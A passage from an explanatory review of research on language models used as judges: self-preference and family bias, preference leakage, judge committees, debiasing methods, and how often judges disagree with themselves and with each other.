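Mahbub and Feng then had each judge rewrite the competing answer in its own words, so that both answers had the judge's style. Self-preference grew, though it should have shrunk further if style were the whole cause. The judges also became better at telling which answer was originally theirs. With no difference in style between the answers, they apparently chose the one they agreed with.

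Style still affects some judges' choices. When the researchers swapped the reasons so that the competitor's correct option came with the judge's wording, the three stronger judges chose that option more often, but the two weaker ones did not.

### Favouring predictable text

A text has low perplexity for a model when the model considers each successive word likely, as it usually does with its own text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour low-perplexity text whoever wrote it, and that self-preference is a side effect of this.

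In a test of eight judges on 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' answers, GPT-4 had the strongest bias toward its own answers. It agreed with the human voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

To test this explanation, the researchers sorted the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Five of six judges clearly favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four of them did so more strongly than people did. The researchers then compared pairs with similar differences in perplexity, some of which included the judge's own answer. For four of the six judges, authorship made no significant difference.

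This is decent evidence for the older, weaker models in the test. The researchers couldn't test GPT-4, the most biased judge, because they couldn't obtain its perplexity values.

Predictability is also hard to separate from what a model treats as correct. If a model treats 12 as the correct answer to a problem, a solution ending in 12 will be more predictable to it than one ending in 15. Low perplexity may then partly reflect the judge's agreement with the text, and Wataoka and colleagues did not separate agreement from predictability.

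### Repeating the same mistake

A model that gets a question wrong may accept the same wrong answer when it acts as a judge. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges grade responses to questions they can't answer. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. They first had to correct the MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had generated, because 15 of the 40 contained a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

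Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators graded the 1,200 responses. Responses without a clear human verdict were removed, and five of the models graded the rest as correct or incorrect. The judges used no reference answer, one they had generated themselves, or one written by a human. The table shows their agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong, human reference |
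|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed less with the humans on questions it had got wrong, and for most judges the drop was large. Those questions may be harder to grade, and kappa also depends on how many of the responses are correct, so the first two columns aren't strictly comparable. The last three columns can be compared because they cover the same responses. A correct reference restored much of the agreement, which suggests that the judges had mainly lacked the right answer.

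The judge's own answer was a poor substitute for a human reference. It helped two of the judges a little, but when GPT-4o had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to a question it couldn't answer, its own answer lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16, while the human reference raised it to 0.83.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a weaker connection between answering and judging. They tested eleven judges on 21 tasks, using responses from three other models. Once they accounted for whether the response was correct, a judge's success at answering a question was only weakly related to its success at grading responses to it in 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset they highlighted. The judges were also too lenient, each overstating the share of correct responses by 11 to 22 percentage points on average.

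That leniency hides part of the problem when a response is correct, so wrong responses are the better test. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, all eleven judges were worse at judging wrong responses when they had got the question wrong themselves. Their scores fell from a range of 0.46–0.75 to a range of 0.30–0.51, where 1 is perfect.

Repeated mistakes therefore explain why self-judging misses so many failures, even without any favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues used the probabilities behind judges' votes to measure how undecided the judges were on questions they had failed. A judge that was undecided about its own answers was usually about as undecided about other models' answers. But some of the larger judges favoured their own wrong answers over other models' answers containing the same mistake. Something besides the shared mistake must affect those judges, and style is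 one possibility.

### Being told who wrote the text

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the models' own writing style as a factor. They gave ten models the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. Each model chose the 20 sentences it considered most useful for a single story and repeated this 30 times, giving 300 selections that contained none of the models' own writing.

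The models still had recognisable preferences. In 50.7% of cases, a simple classifier correctly identified which model had made a selection, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

In the first experiment, all ten models scored every selection, with its source hidden, from 1 to 7 on four qualities: originality, coherence, how closely the elements depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. Seven models scored their own selections higher on average than the others'. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models scored their own selections significantly lower than the others'.

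The researchers then used a regression to adjust for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections. Across all ten judges, a judge's own selections still had an advantage of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Both had given one of two adjacent scores in at least 81% of their ratings on each scale. Such weak judging can look like self-preference, as it can in the clinical rankings, so there is a good reason to exclude these two.

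Still, the result depends partly on that choice. A second analysis kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. It found no significant self-preference on average, but the effect had a standard deviation of roughly half a point across judges. Some judges may therefore favour their own selections while others mark them down.

The second experiment tested the effect of the labels. For each judge, the researchers made 40 pairs. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and another model's selection that the judge had scored almost equally in the first experiment. Since each model had made only 30 selections, some appeared in more than one pair. The judge scored each selection again, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

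On average, a selection scored 0.43 points higher when the label attributed it to the judge. The true source changed the score by only 0.02 points, and the label had the same effect whether it was true or false. The table shows how much the scores under each label differed from those the judge gave without labels.

| Judge | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
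| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but most of the difference came from marking down work attributed to another model. On average, the "own" label added 0.15 points and the "another model" label subtracted 0.28. An evaluator who tells the self-judge that the response is its own, and the cross-judge that another model wrote it, could therefore create disputes unrelated to the response.

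Chae and colleagues repeated the label experiment with 90 research proposals, which a model outside the panel had first rewritten in a uniform style. On a scale of 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. The label therefore doesn't make a judge more generous on every criterion, and its effect was smaller here than in the story task.

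Real model names can affect a judge differently from the labels "own" and "another". Chae and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues in which the name "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model was judging. Reputation may therefore confound any test that uses names, including the clinical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, where showing the names slightly reduced self-preference.

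Blind evaluations have no labels, so labels can't explain self-preference in them. The first experiment doesn't rule out the other explanations, because the judges may have been unable to recognise their own selections, all the sentences came from the same list, and there was no correct answer. But it does show that a model's taste in choosing material doesn't necessarily make it score its own choices higher.

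### Hiding the author and rewriting the text

Hiding authorship prevents the label effect and takes almost no effort, but it doesn't change which claims the judge accepts as true. The evaluator also has to remove indirect labels, such as an instruction to "check your answer" or a conversation history that shows the response as the judge's previous turn. A neutral phrase like "the response below" works for both judging passes.

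Rewriting the response is riskier. Replacing words with synonyms helped in Mahbub and Feng's comparisons of a right answer with a wrong one, but it also made some judges less accurate overall. Across all these comparisons, including those in which the judge's own answer was right, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, with DeepSeek-V3 losing 2.8 percentage points.

Pass-or-fail grading has no competing answer to rewrite, so the evaluator would have to alter the response being graded. Even a small change could remove or add an error, especially in code or a legal argument. The gain of a few points doesn't seem worth that risk when the evaluator can use a different judge.

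### Longer reasoning and reference answers

Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict gives it a chance to notice an error. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that this reduced self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, self-preference fell for some models but tended to rise for the Qwen models and on MMLU.

More elaborate prompts can improve judging in general without eliminating self-preference. In another paper called *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared nine ways of reducing bias in five judges. The best one raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rate by 11.5 percentage points, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were not statistically significant. The largest bias was toward certain formatting, usually headings and bullet points over plain prose.

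The correction for self-preference with the strongest evidence is giving the judge a correct reference answer. In *No Free Labels*, judges on average passed more wrong responses from themselves than from other models. A human-written reference reduced both this gap and their overall errors.

Having people check a model's answers instead of writing references themselves is a reasonable way to save time. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across all five judges, average kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked, and 0.69 with a human-written one. A deliberately wrong reference lowered it to 0.21. However, they warn that giving a judge references it wrote itself can increase self-preference even while overall agreement improves.

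Lin and colleagues are more optimistic about using unchecked answers as references. On MMLU-Pro, models that answered more than half of the questions correctly graded better when given their own answers as references. Lin and colleagues caution that this threshold will vary between datasets and that a wrong reference can make a judge mark a correct response as wrong.

That result doesn't apply to self-judging, because the judges were grading other models' responses. If a model grades its response against its own second attempt, both may contain the same mistake, and the comparison will then seem to confirm the wrong answer. The second attempt can still expose a mistake that the model makes only occasionally.

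A good reference answer works well for judging a calculation or a factual question, but an essay or a piece of advice can be good in ways that the reference doesn't cover.

### Reviewing the first verdict

A judge could also check its own verdict. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested this on 534 items with human labels. Most were model responses that a judge had to check for problems such as harmful advice, malicious code or factual errors.

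Each of six models first gave a verdict and an explanation in response to one of three prompts. The same model then received the original task, its first output, and a new prompt with instructions to look for errors in the reasoning and verdict, and either confirm the verdict or replace it.

The F1 score fell for nearly all of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. This score combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The two smallest models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, lost the most. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average F1 score fell by only 0.01, and the few improvements were minimal.

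A change of 0.01 on 534 items could easily be chance, so for the stronger models the experiment shows no benefit but no clear harm either. All six models are old by late-2026 standards, and a current model may review its verdicts better. But the review adds no information. The model sees the same response with the same gaps in its knowledge, plus its own earlier explanation. Biskupski and Kleber relate their result to earlier findings by Huang and colleagues that models often fail to correct their reasoning without outside feedback.

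A related prompt, which also did poorly, told the judge to write its own answer first, compare the response with it, and then look for errors in its assessment. In a preliminary round with 30 models, this prompt generally gave worse and less consistent results than prompts with detailed criteria, so the researchers dropped it. An evaluator who can make a second call per response will probably learn more by checking the response against a verified reference or sending it to another model.

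### What a self-judging pass is still good for

A self-judge's fail verdicts can be more trustworthy than its passes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses truly fail, and the self-judge has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It correctly fails 120 responses and wrongly fails 16, so 88% of its fail verdicts are right. But its 864 passes include the other 80 bad responses, or 40% of the true failures. The evaluator can use the fail verdicts to find problems quickly, but shouldn't report the pass rate as the model's success rate. The fail verdicts are only reliable if the false-alarm rate is low, which the evaluator has to check against reference labels.

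Self-judging is also adequate for some tasks if the judge has a verified reference answer. Given a human-written reference, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.81 on questions it had got wrong, although the responses it judged came from all six models, not just GPT-4o. If the reference settles the question, the judge mainly has to compare two answers, so its own earlier mistake matters less.

Finally, some products rely on a model to check its own work before a user sees it. For these products, the self-judging pass measures how many of its own failures the model would catch in use. The test should then copy the product's prompt, including any statement that the response is the model's own, because removing that statement could make the model look like a better checker than it is.

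## Which model should be the second judge?

A second judge helps most when it grades well and doesn't share the first judge's mistakes and preferences. Choosing a model with a different name doesn't guarantee this. Developers train models on other models' answers, build on other companies' base models and release several sizes of the same design, so two judges can be closely related without the evaluator knowing.

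### Preference leakage

Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a larger one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether judges favour the students of models they are related to. They distinguish three relations between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers:

- **Same model:** the judge wrote the answers itself.
- **Inheritance:** a developer made one of the two by training the other further, or by training on its outputs.
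- **Same family:** the two are versions or sizes of one design, such as GPT.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen2.5 14B on each model's answers. The three original models then judged these student models in pairwise comparisons on two sets of open-ended questions.

Call the student trained on model $i$'s answers student $i$, and let $W(i,j)$ be its win rate when model $j$ judges. The average of the two judges' figures for student $i$ is

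$$A(i,j) = \frac{W(i,i) + W(i,j)}{2},$$

and the preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i) - A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j) - A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right).$$

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student 60% of the wins against Gemini's student, and Gemini does the same for its own. Each student then gets 60% from one judge and 40% from the other, for an average of 50%. The 60% each judge gives its own student is 20% higher than that average, so the score is 20%.

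The score doesn't show which judge is biased. If Gemini were fair and split the wins evenly, while GPT-4o gave its own student 70%, the score would still be about 21%. A score near zero is ambiguous too, because the two judges may both be fair or may share a bias.

| Pair of models | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
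| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but both of the high-scoring pairs include Gemini. Gemini alone may have favoured its student models, or GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences that differ from Gemini's. In the second case, Llama would be a poor second judge for GPT-4o, even though a different company made it.

The researchers compared the three relations by taking the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash and changing either the judges or the training data.

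| Relation | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash judge their own students | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | They judge new students trained on their students' answers | 19.3% with the same prompts, 22.3% with different ones |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge the original students | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judge the original students | 2.8% |

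The preference hardly weakened when it passed through a second generation of students, but it was much smaller when the judge was only from the same model family. The 2.8% may understate the family effect, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges, and judges that guessed at random would score about zero whatever their relation to the student. All these figures come from a single pair of model families.

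The three judges favoured their own students, but when asked whether an answer came from their student, they did about as well as guessing. An evaluator therefore can't establish that a judge is independent by asking it whether the text looks familiar. The students' answers did carry recognisable traits, because a small classifier trained to identify the student named the right one 82.4% of the time. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%.

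Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as maths. It grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model, and there was no threshold below which it vanished. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so an evaluator can exclude a judge known to be related but can rarely prove that two models are unrelated.

### How much do judges favour their families?

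How lenient a judge is towards related models varies by family. On programming tests, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was 11.9 times as likely to pass a failing program from its relative GPT-oss-120B as one from an unrelated model. GPT-oss-120B was 9 times as likely to pass a failing program from GPT-5 as one from an unrelated model. The same ratio was 1.6 to 1.7 for the two Claude judges and about 1 for the two larger Gemma models. On medical rubrics, the Claude and Llama judges were slightly harder on their relatives than on other models. The GPT ratios may partly reflect failures that are difficult to spot, as with GPT-5's ratio for its own programs, but they are large enough to rule out GPT-oss-120B as a check on GPT-5.

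Judges that grade image captions show a similar pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), twelve models that handle both images and text each captioned 4,500 photographs, then scored the captions from all twelve. The researchers adjusted the scores for each judge's strictness and for how well each model's captions did overall. Every judge scored its own captions higher than the average judge did.

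Four of the twelve models are built on Alibaba's Qwen language models. Of the 12 scores these four gave one another's captions, 9 were above average, the second-highest count for any group of four in the study. One of them, Molmo, comes from the Allen Institute for AI. An evaluator who pairs Molmo with a Qwen model has judges from two organisations but with a common base, so looking up the base model as well as the maker is useful.

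LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, favoured two of its successors, which reuse parts of its training data or design. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which have no publicly known relation, also favoured each other strongly. Koyama and colleagues could not determine the cause, since the makers of closed models don't publish their training data. The adjusted scores are in standard deviations, so they measure how unusual a judge's opinion is but not how many points it adds to a caption.

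A judge's character, meaning the dispositions and values its developer trains into it, may matter more than its model family. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, asked models trained to have different characters to score the same stories. The judge's character shifted its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family. Two models from one family could therefore disagree because training made one stricter, so their disagreement would be weak evidence that they judge independently.

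### Tastes that unrelated models share

Cross-judging can't reveal a bias that both judges share. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The five models had also written the model descriptions, so Żatuchin could check whether each one favoured its own text more than its general preference for model-written text would predict.

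The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect a preference of 5 points, but not one of 2 or 3. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no extra preference for each other's text either, but one pair of models from the same family is too few to establish whether family membership affects judging.

The shared preference was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time, and one did so 95% of the time. People chose them 36% of the time. If the aim was to predict people's choices, using any of these models as the second judge would have confirmed the first one's mistake.

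Shared errors can also bias a judge. The Decoder reported on CAPA, a measure of how far two models make the same errors, and on experiments in which judges tended to favour models whose errors resembled their own. The evaluator can test for this by giving the candidate and the possible second judge the same questions with known answers and counting how often they choose the same wrong answer. A high overlap is a warning that the judge may favour the candidate, even if the two models have no known relation.

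### Panels and committees

The evaluator can use several models instead of a single second judge. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga et al., 2024) proposes using a panel of smaller models from different families in place of one large judge. This is meant to reduce the influence of each model's preference for its own answers, because the others can outvote it.

Pombal and colleagues tested a committee of five judges, each from a different model family, that decided by majority vote. For each judge, the table shows how much more often its own failing programs were wrongly passed than those of unrelated models, first when it judged alone and then when the committee judged.

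| Member | Ratio when it judges alone | Committee's ratio for the same member |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The reduction was clear for every member except Qwen. On the simple instructions of IFEval, where the ratios were already close to 1, none of the changes was statistically significant.

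The remaining 4.2 for GPT-5 is probably not all self-preference. GPT-5 has one vote in five, so the committee wrongly passes one of GPT-5's failures only if at least two other judges also pass it. Some of these failures must be hard for several judges to detect, and the judges' errors did overlap more than chance would predict. Adding judges that miss the same failures would not fix this.

Pombal and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to including accurate judges and only slightly to mixing families, but their analysis doesn't establish this. For all 2,497 possible committees of two to six judges, they predicted the average of the members' individual self-preference ratios, before any vote. More accurate committees also had *higher* averages, which is unsurprising because GPT-5 is both the most accurate judge and the one with the highest ratio. Accuracy is still a good reason to choose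 a judge, but how much it reduces a committee's self-preference remains untested.

The candidate and other models in its family should not vote on the candidate's responses. On the medical rubrics, where a panel's majority vote served as the reference, GPT-oss-120B seemed to have no self-preference, with a ratio of 1.00. But its own vote had helped set that reference, and when the researchers removed its family from the panel, the ratio rose to 1.26.

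A committee can also weight its members instead of counting votes. Koyama and colleagues combined five captioning judges with weights fitted to human ratings. The twelve models had scored their own captions between 0.86 and 3.03 standard deviations above the average judge. The combined judge's scores for the same captions ranged from 0.90 standard deviations below the average judge to 0.67 above. The combined judge matched human ratings about as well as GPT-4o alone on one test set and slightly less well on another, but it requires running five models.

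### Correcting judges toward their consensus

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, tried to correct each judge's preferences without human labels. UDA stands for Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment. It works with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player gains more points for beating a stronger opponent. After each comparison, model $i$'s rating changes by

$$K(s - p),$$

where $p$ is its expected chance of winning, $s$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the change. With the usual $K$ of 32, a win between two equally rated models adds $32 \times (1 - 0.5) = 16$ points.

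UDA uses a small neural network to choose $K$ and $s$ for each comparison. The network receives numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can detect when the winner resembles the judge's answer. It might then set $K$ to 20 and $s$ to 0.7, and the win would add only 4 points. During training, the network learns to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' ordinary ratings.

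Ten models judged one another's answers. The researchers trained the network on one set of questions and tested it on 100 new questions whose answers people had also judged. The typical spread between the judges' ratings of the same model fell from 194 points to 71, and the judges' average correlation with the human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

The plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings did better still, with a correlation of 0.89. An evaluator who has already run ten judges should therefore just average their ratings. UDA would be more useful for correcting a single judge afterwards, but the test used the same ten judges as the training, so it doesn't show whether the correction works for a new judge.

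Zhang and colleagues also trained a version without access to the judge's own answer. The spread between judges fell further, to 66 points, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, well below that of the uncorrected judges, so making judges agree can make them worse. The researchers acknowledge that a bias shared by most of the judges would survive the correction, since the consensus contains it. The method also requires comparisons between answers, so it doesn't apply directly to pass-or-fail grading.

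### When the unrelated judge is weaker

An unrelated judge can add more error than it removes. On the programming tests, Gemma 3 27B had almost no self-preference, but only 77% of its verdicts were right, compared with 97% of GPT-5's. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemma as the judge of GPT-5's programs would remove the self-preference but probably produce more wrong verdicts.

Whether a weaker judge is still worth using depends on what happens to the disputed cases. We can compare two hypothetical candidates for second judge, each paired with the earlier hypothetical self-judge that missed 80 of the 200 true failures among 1,000 responses.

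| | Strong related judge | Weaker unrelated judge |
|---|---|---|
| True failures caught, out of 200 | 130 | 130 |
| Caught among the 80 the self-judge missed | 20 | 45 |
| Good responses wrongly failed, out of 800 | 16 | 80 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 86 | 150 |

If the second judge's verdict is final, the related judge is the better choice because it makes 86 errors, compared with 150 for the unrelated judge. If a reliable resolver checks every disputed case, the unrelated judge is better. The only failures missed are then those that both judges pass, and there are 35 of these with the unrelated judge and 60 with the related one. However, the unrelated judge also produces many more disputed cases, most of them good responses that the weaker judge failed.

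An evaluator can test possible second judges before choosing one. Each judge grades a set of the candidate's responses that already have reference labels, and the evaluator compares the judges' false-alarm rates and the share of the self-judge's missed failures that each one catches. A random sample may contain too few of these missed failures for a useful comparison. In the example, 200 random responses would contain only about 16. Questions with an answer key can supply more, since a program can easily find the failures, but these questions may not represent the open-ended ones in the real test.

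Sometimes the only competent judge is related to one of the models it judges. Li and colleagues looked at human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4 wrongly chose that model more often than it wrongly chose the other one, by 17.8 points. Adjusting the verdicts with a correction estimated on separate examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points, while a prompt meant to reduce the bias left it at 18.3. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a correction estimated from examples is a better fallback than an instruction to be fair.

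### Using a competitor as the judge

Independence isn't always necessary. If an evaluator wants to show that model A is better than model B, B itself can be a useful judge, because any self-preference then works against the conclusion. Let $d$ be A's true lead and $b$ the judge's bias toward B. The judge reports a lead of

$$d - b.$$

If $b$ is zero or more and B reports that A leads by 8 points, A's true lead is at least 8. If A also favours itself and reports a 20-point lead when judging the same answers, its true lead is between 8 and 20. But if B puts itself ahead, the evaluator learns little, because B's lead could come from better answers or from its bias.

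The argument fails if B underrates its own answers, as some models do. Llama 4 Maverick scored its own answers more harshly than others' on the medical rubrics, so a win it gave a rival there could partly reflect that harshness. The argument also doesn't account for biases other than self-preference. If both models favor long answers and A writes longer ones, B may prefer A's answers because of their length.

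A failure rate involves no rival model for the judge to favour, but the same reasoning applies to leniency. A high failure rate is more convincing if the judge is lenient toward the model and seldom raises false alarms. The self-judge may fit that description. Showing that a model rarely fails requires a judge with a high detection rate.

### Re-judging with another family

*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) shows what a second judge can add to a finished experiment. Five copies of one model discussed a false claim, such as that eating lemons cures cancer, and then received a correction. In some discussions, when the copies' answers became too similar, a prompt told every copy to find a flaw in the group's view. With GPT-4o mini, this raised the share of discussions that gave up the false claim from 43.9% to 61.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share stayed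 about the same, at 27.1% without the prompt and 26.1% with it.

The main judge was also GPT-4o mini, so harsh grading of Gemini's discussions might have hidden an improvement. To check, Arman had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite grade 124 of the discussions with the same prompt. The table shows the number of discussions, out of 31 in each row, in which each judge found that the false claim was given up.

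| Discussions | GPT-4o mini as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, without the prompt | 16 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini, with the prompt | 21 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the prompt | 8 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the prompt | 5 | 3 |

The Gemini judge passed fewer of Gemini's discussions than the GPT judge did, although a judge that favoured its own family should have passed more. Arman treats this as decisive, but the evidence is a little weaker than that because the Gemini judge was stricter with both models. The gap between the two models' pass rates is a fairer test. It shrank only from 39 percentage points to 31 under the Gemini judge, so favouritism by the GPT judge is unlikely to explain most of it.

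The evidence about the prompt itself is weaker. The rise from 11 to 14 discussions could easily be due to chance, and a judge that passes only 3 of 31 may miss a real improvement.

The second judge was also less accurate. One person graded 52 turns from the discussions without seeing the automated verdicts, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.66 with the GPT judge and 0.22 with the Gemini judge. The two judges had disagreed on more than half of those turns, so both values are probably lower than a random sample would give. Arman kept GPT-4o mini as the main judge and used the Gemini judge only as supporting evidence.

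This kind of re-judging can make it unlikely that a result came from one judge's bias toward its own model family. It can't rule out an error that both judges make, such as accepting discussions that repeat the correction but keep the false claim. Finding such an error requires reference labels from a source other than the two judges.

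## What do agreement and disagreement between two judges show?

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same response even when nothing has changed between runs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a judge's reasoning can differ each time. Two copies of the same model would therefore disagree on some responses, and an evaluator needs to know how many before drawing conclusions from disagreements between two different models.

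### How often a judge disagrees with itself

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how consistently two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge the same pair of answers. The test used 29 questions, each with two answers of similar quality, and the models compared each pair 50 times. A question's flip rate is the share of the 50 runs that went against the most common verdict.

The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but most flips came from a minority of questions. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge had eight questions with a flip rate above 20%. One question reached 56%, which was possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

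Yagubyan takes the average flip rate to mean that one comparison in seven would change on a second run. The real figure is probably higher, because the less common verdict can occur in either run. If a judge picks answer A in 80% of runs and answer B in the rest, its flip rate is 20%, but two runs differ with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$. The average flip rates for the easy and hard questions imply that two single runs would have differed on between 14% and 23% of the comparisons.

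These pairs were hard to judge because both answers were good. Flip rates stayed below 5% on knowledge questions and reached 39% for GPT-4o-mini on coding. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, also reduced flips. At a temperature of 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably come from rounding and from how the provider's computers batch requests.

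Another remedy is to run the judge several times and take a majority vote. A single run matched the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, while the majority of three runs matched it about 90% of the time and the majority of eleven runs 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs. Repetition only recovers the judge's usual verdict, so it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

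Stronger models have the same problem when the answers are close. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Sage, a test that shows a judge each pair of answers in both orders and checks whether it picks the same winner. In the hard version, one model wrote all six answers to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the best performers, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. That figure combines random variation with the effect of answer order, so it overstates the noise in pass-or-fail grading, where the judge sees only one response.

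### How much of a disagreement is noise?

Yagubyan's two judges preferred the same answer on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%, with a kappa of 0.51. Each judge's preference was its majority verdict over 50 runs, which averages out most of the noise, so the seven disagreements are mostly real differences between the judges. In three of them, GPT-4.1-mini declared a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner. GPT-4o-mini had written one answer in every pair, so self-preference may have influenced its verdicts. With only 29 questions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 58% to 88%.

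*Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement between models with each model's agreement with itself. The paper's system audits document search, and its judge decides whether a document adds information missing from an earlier answer. Three OpenAI models each judged the same 1,000 documents three times.

| Judge | Agreement with itself | Agreement with GPT-4.1 (95% interval) | Kappa with GPT-4.1 |
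|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | | |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89.5% | 74–83% | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 81–89% | 0.54 |

GPT-4.1's judgments differed between runs on 6% of the documents, while GPT-5.5's judgments differed from GPT-4.1's on 11% to 19%. Noise therefore explains only part of the disagreement between the two models. Joshi and colleagues treat GPT-4.1's 94.0% agreement with itself as the highest agreement that any model could reach with it. But they measured self-agreement between single runs and agreement between models on the majority of three runs, which varies less. The highest possible agreement is therefore somewhat above 94.0%, and noise explains even less of the disagreement than their figure implies.

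When both figures come from single runs, the evaluator can calculate the contribution of noise. Suppose one judge fails a particular response with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$. They disagree with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) = p(1-p) + q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

Two runs of the first judge differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two runs of the second with probability $2q(1-q)$. The first two terms on the right therefore add up to the average of the two judges' rates of disagreement with themselves. The last term measures the real difference between the judges. The same holds for averages over all the responses.

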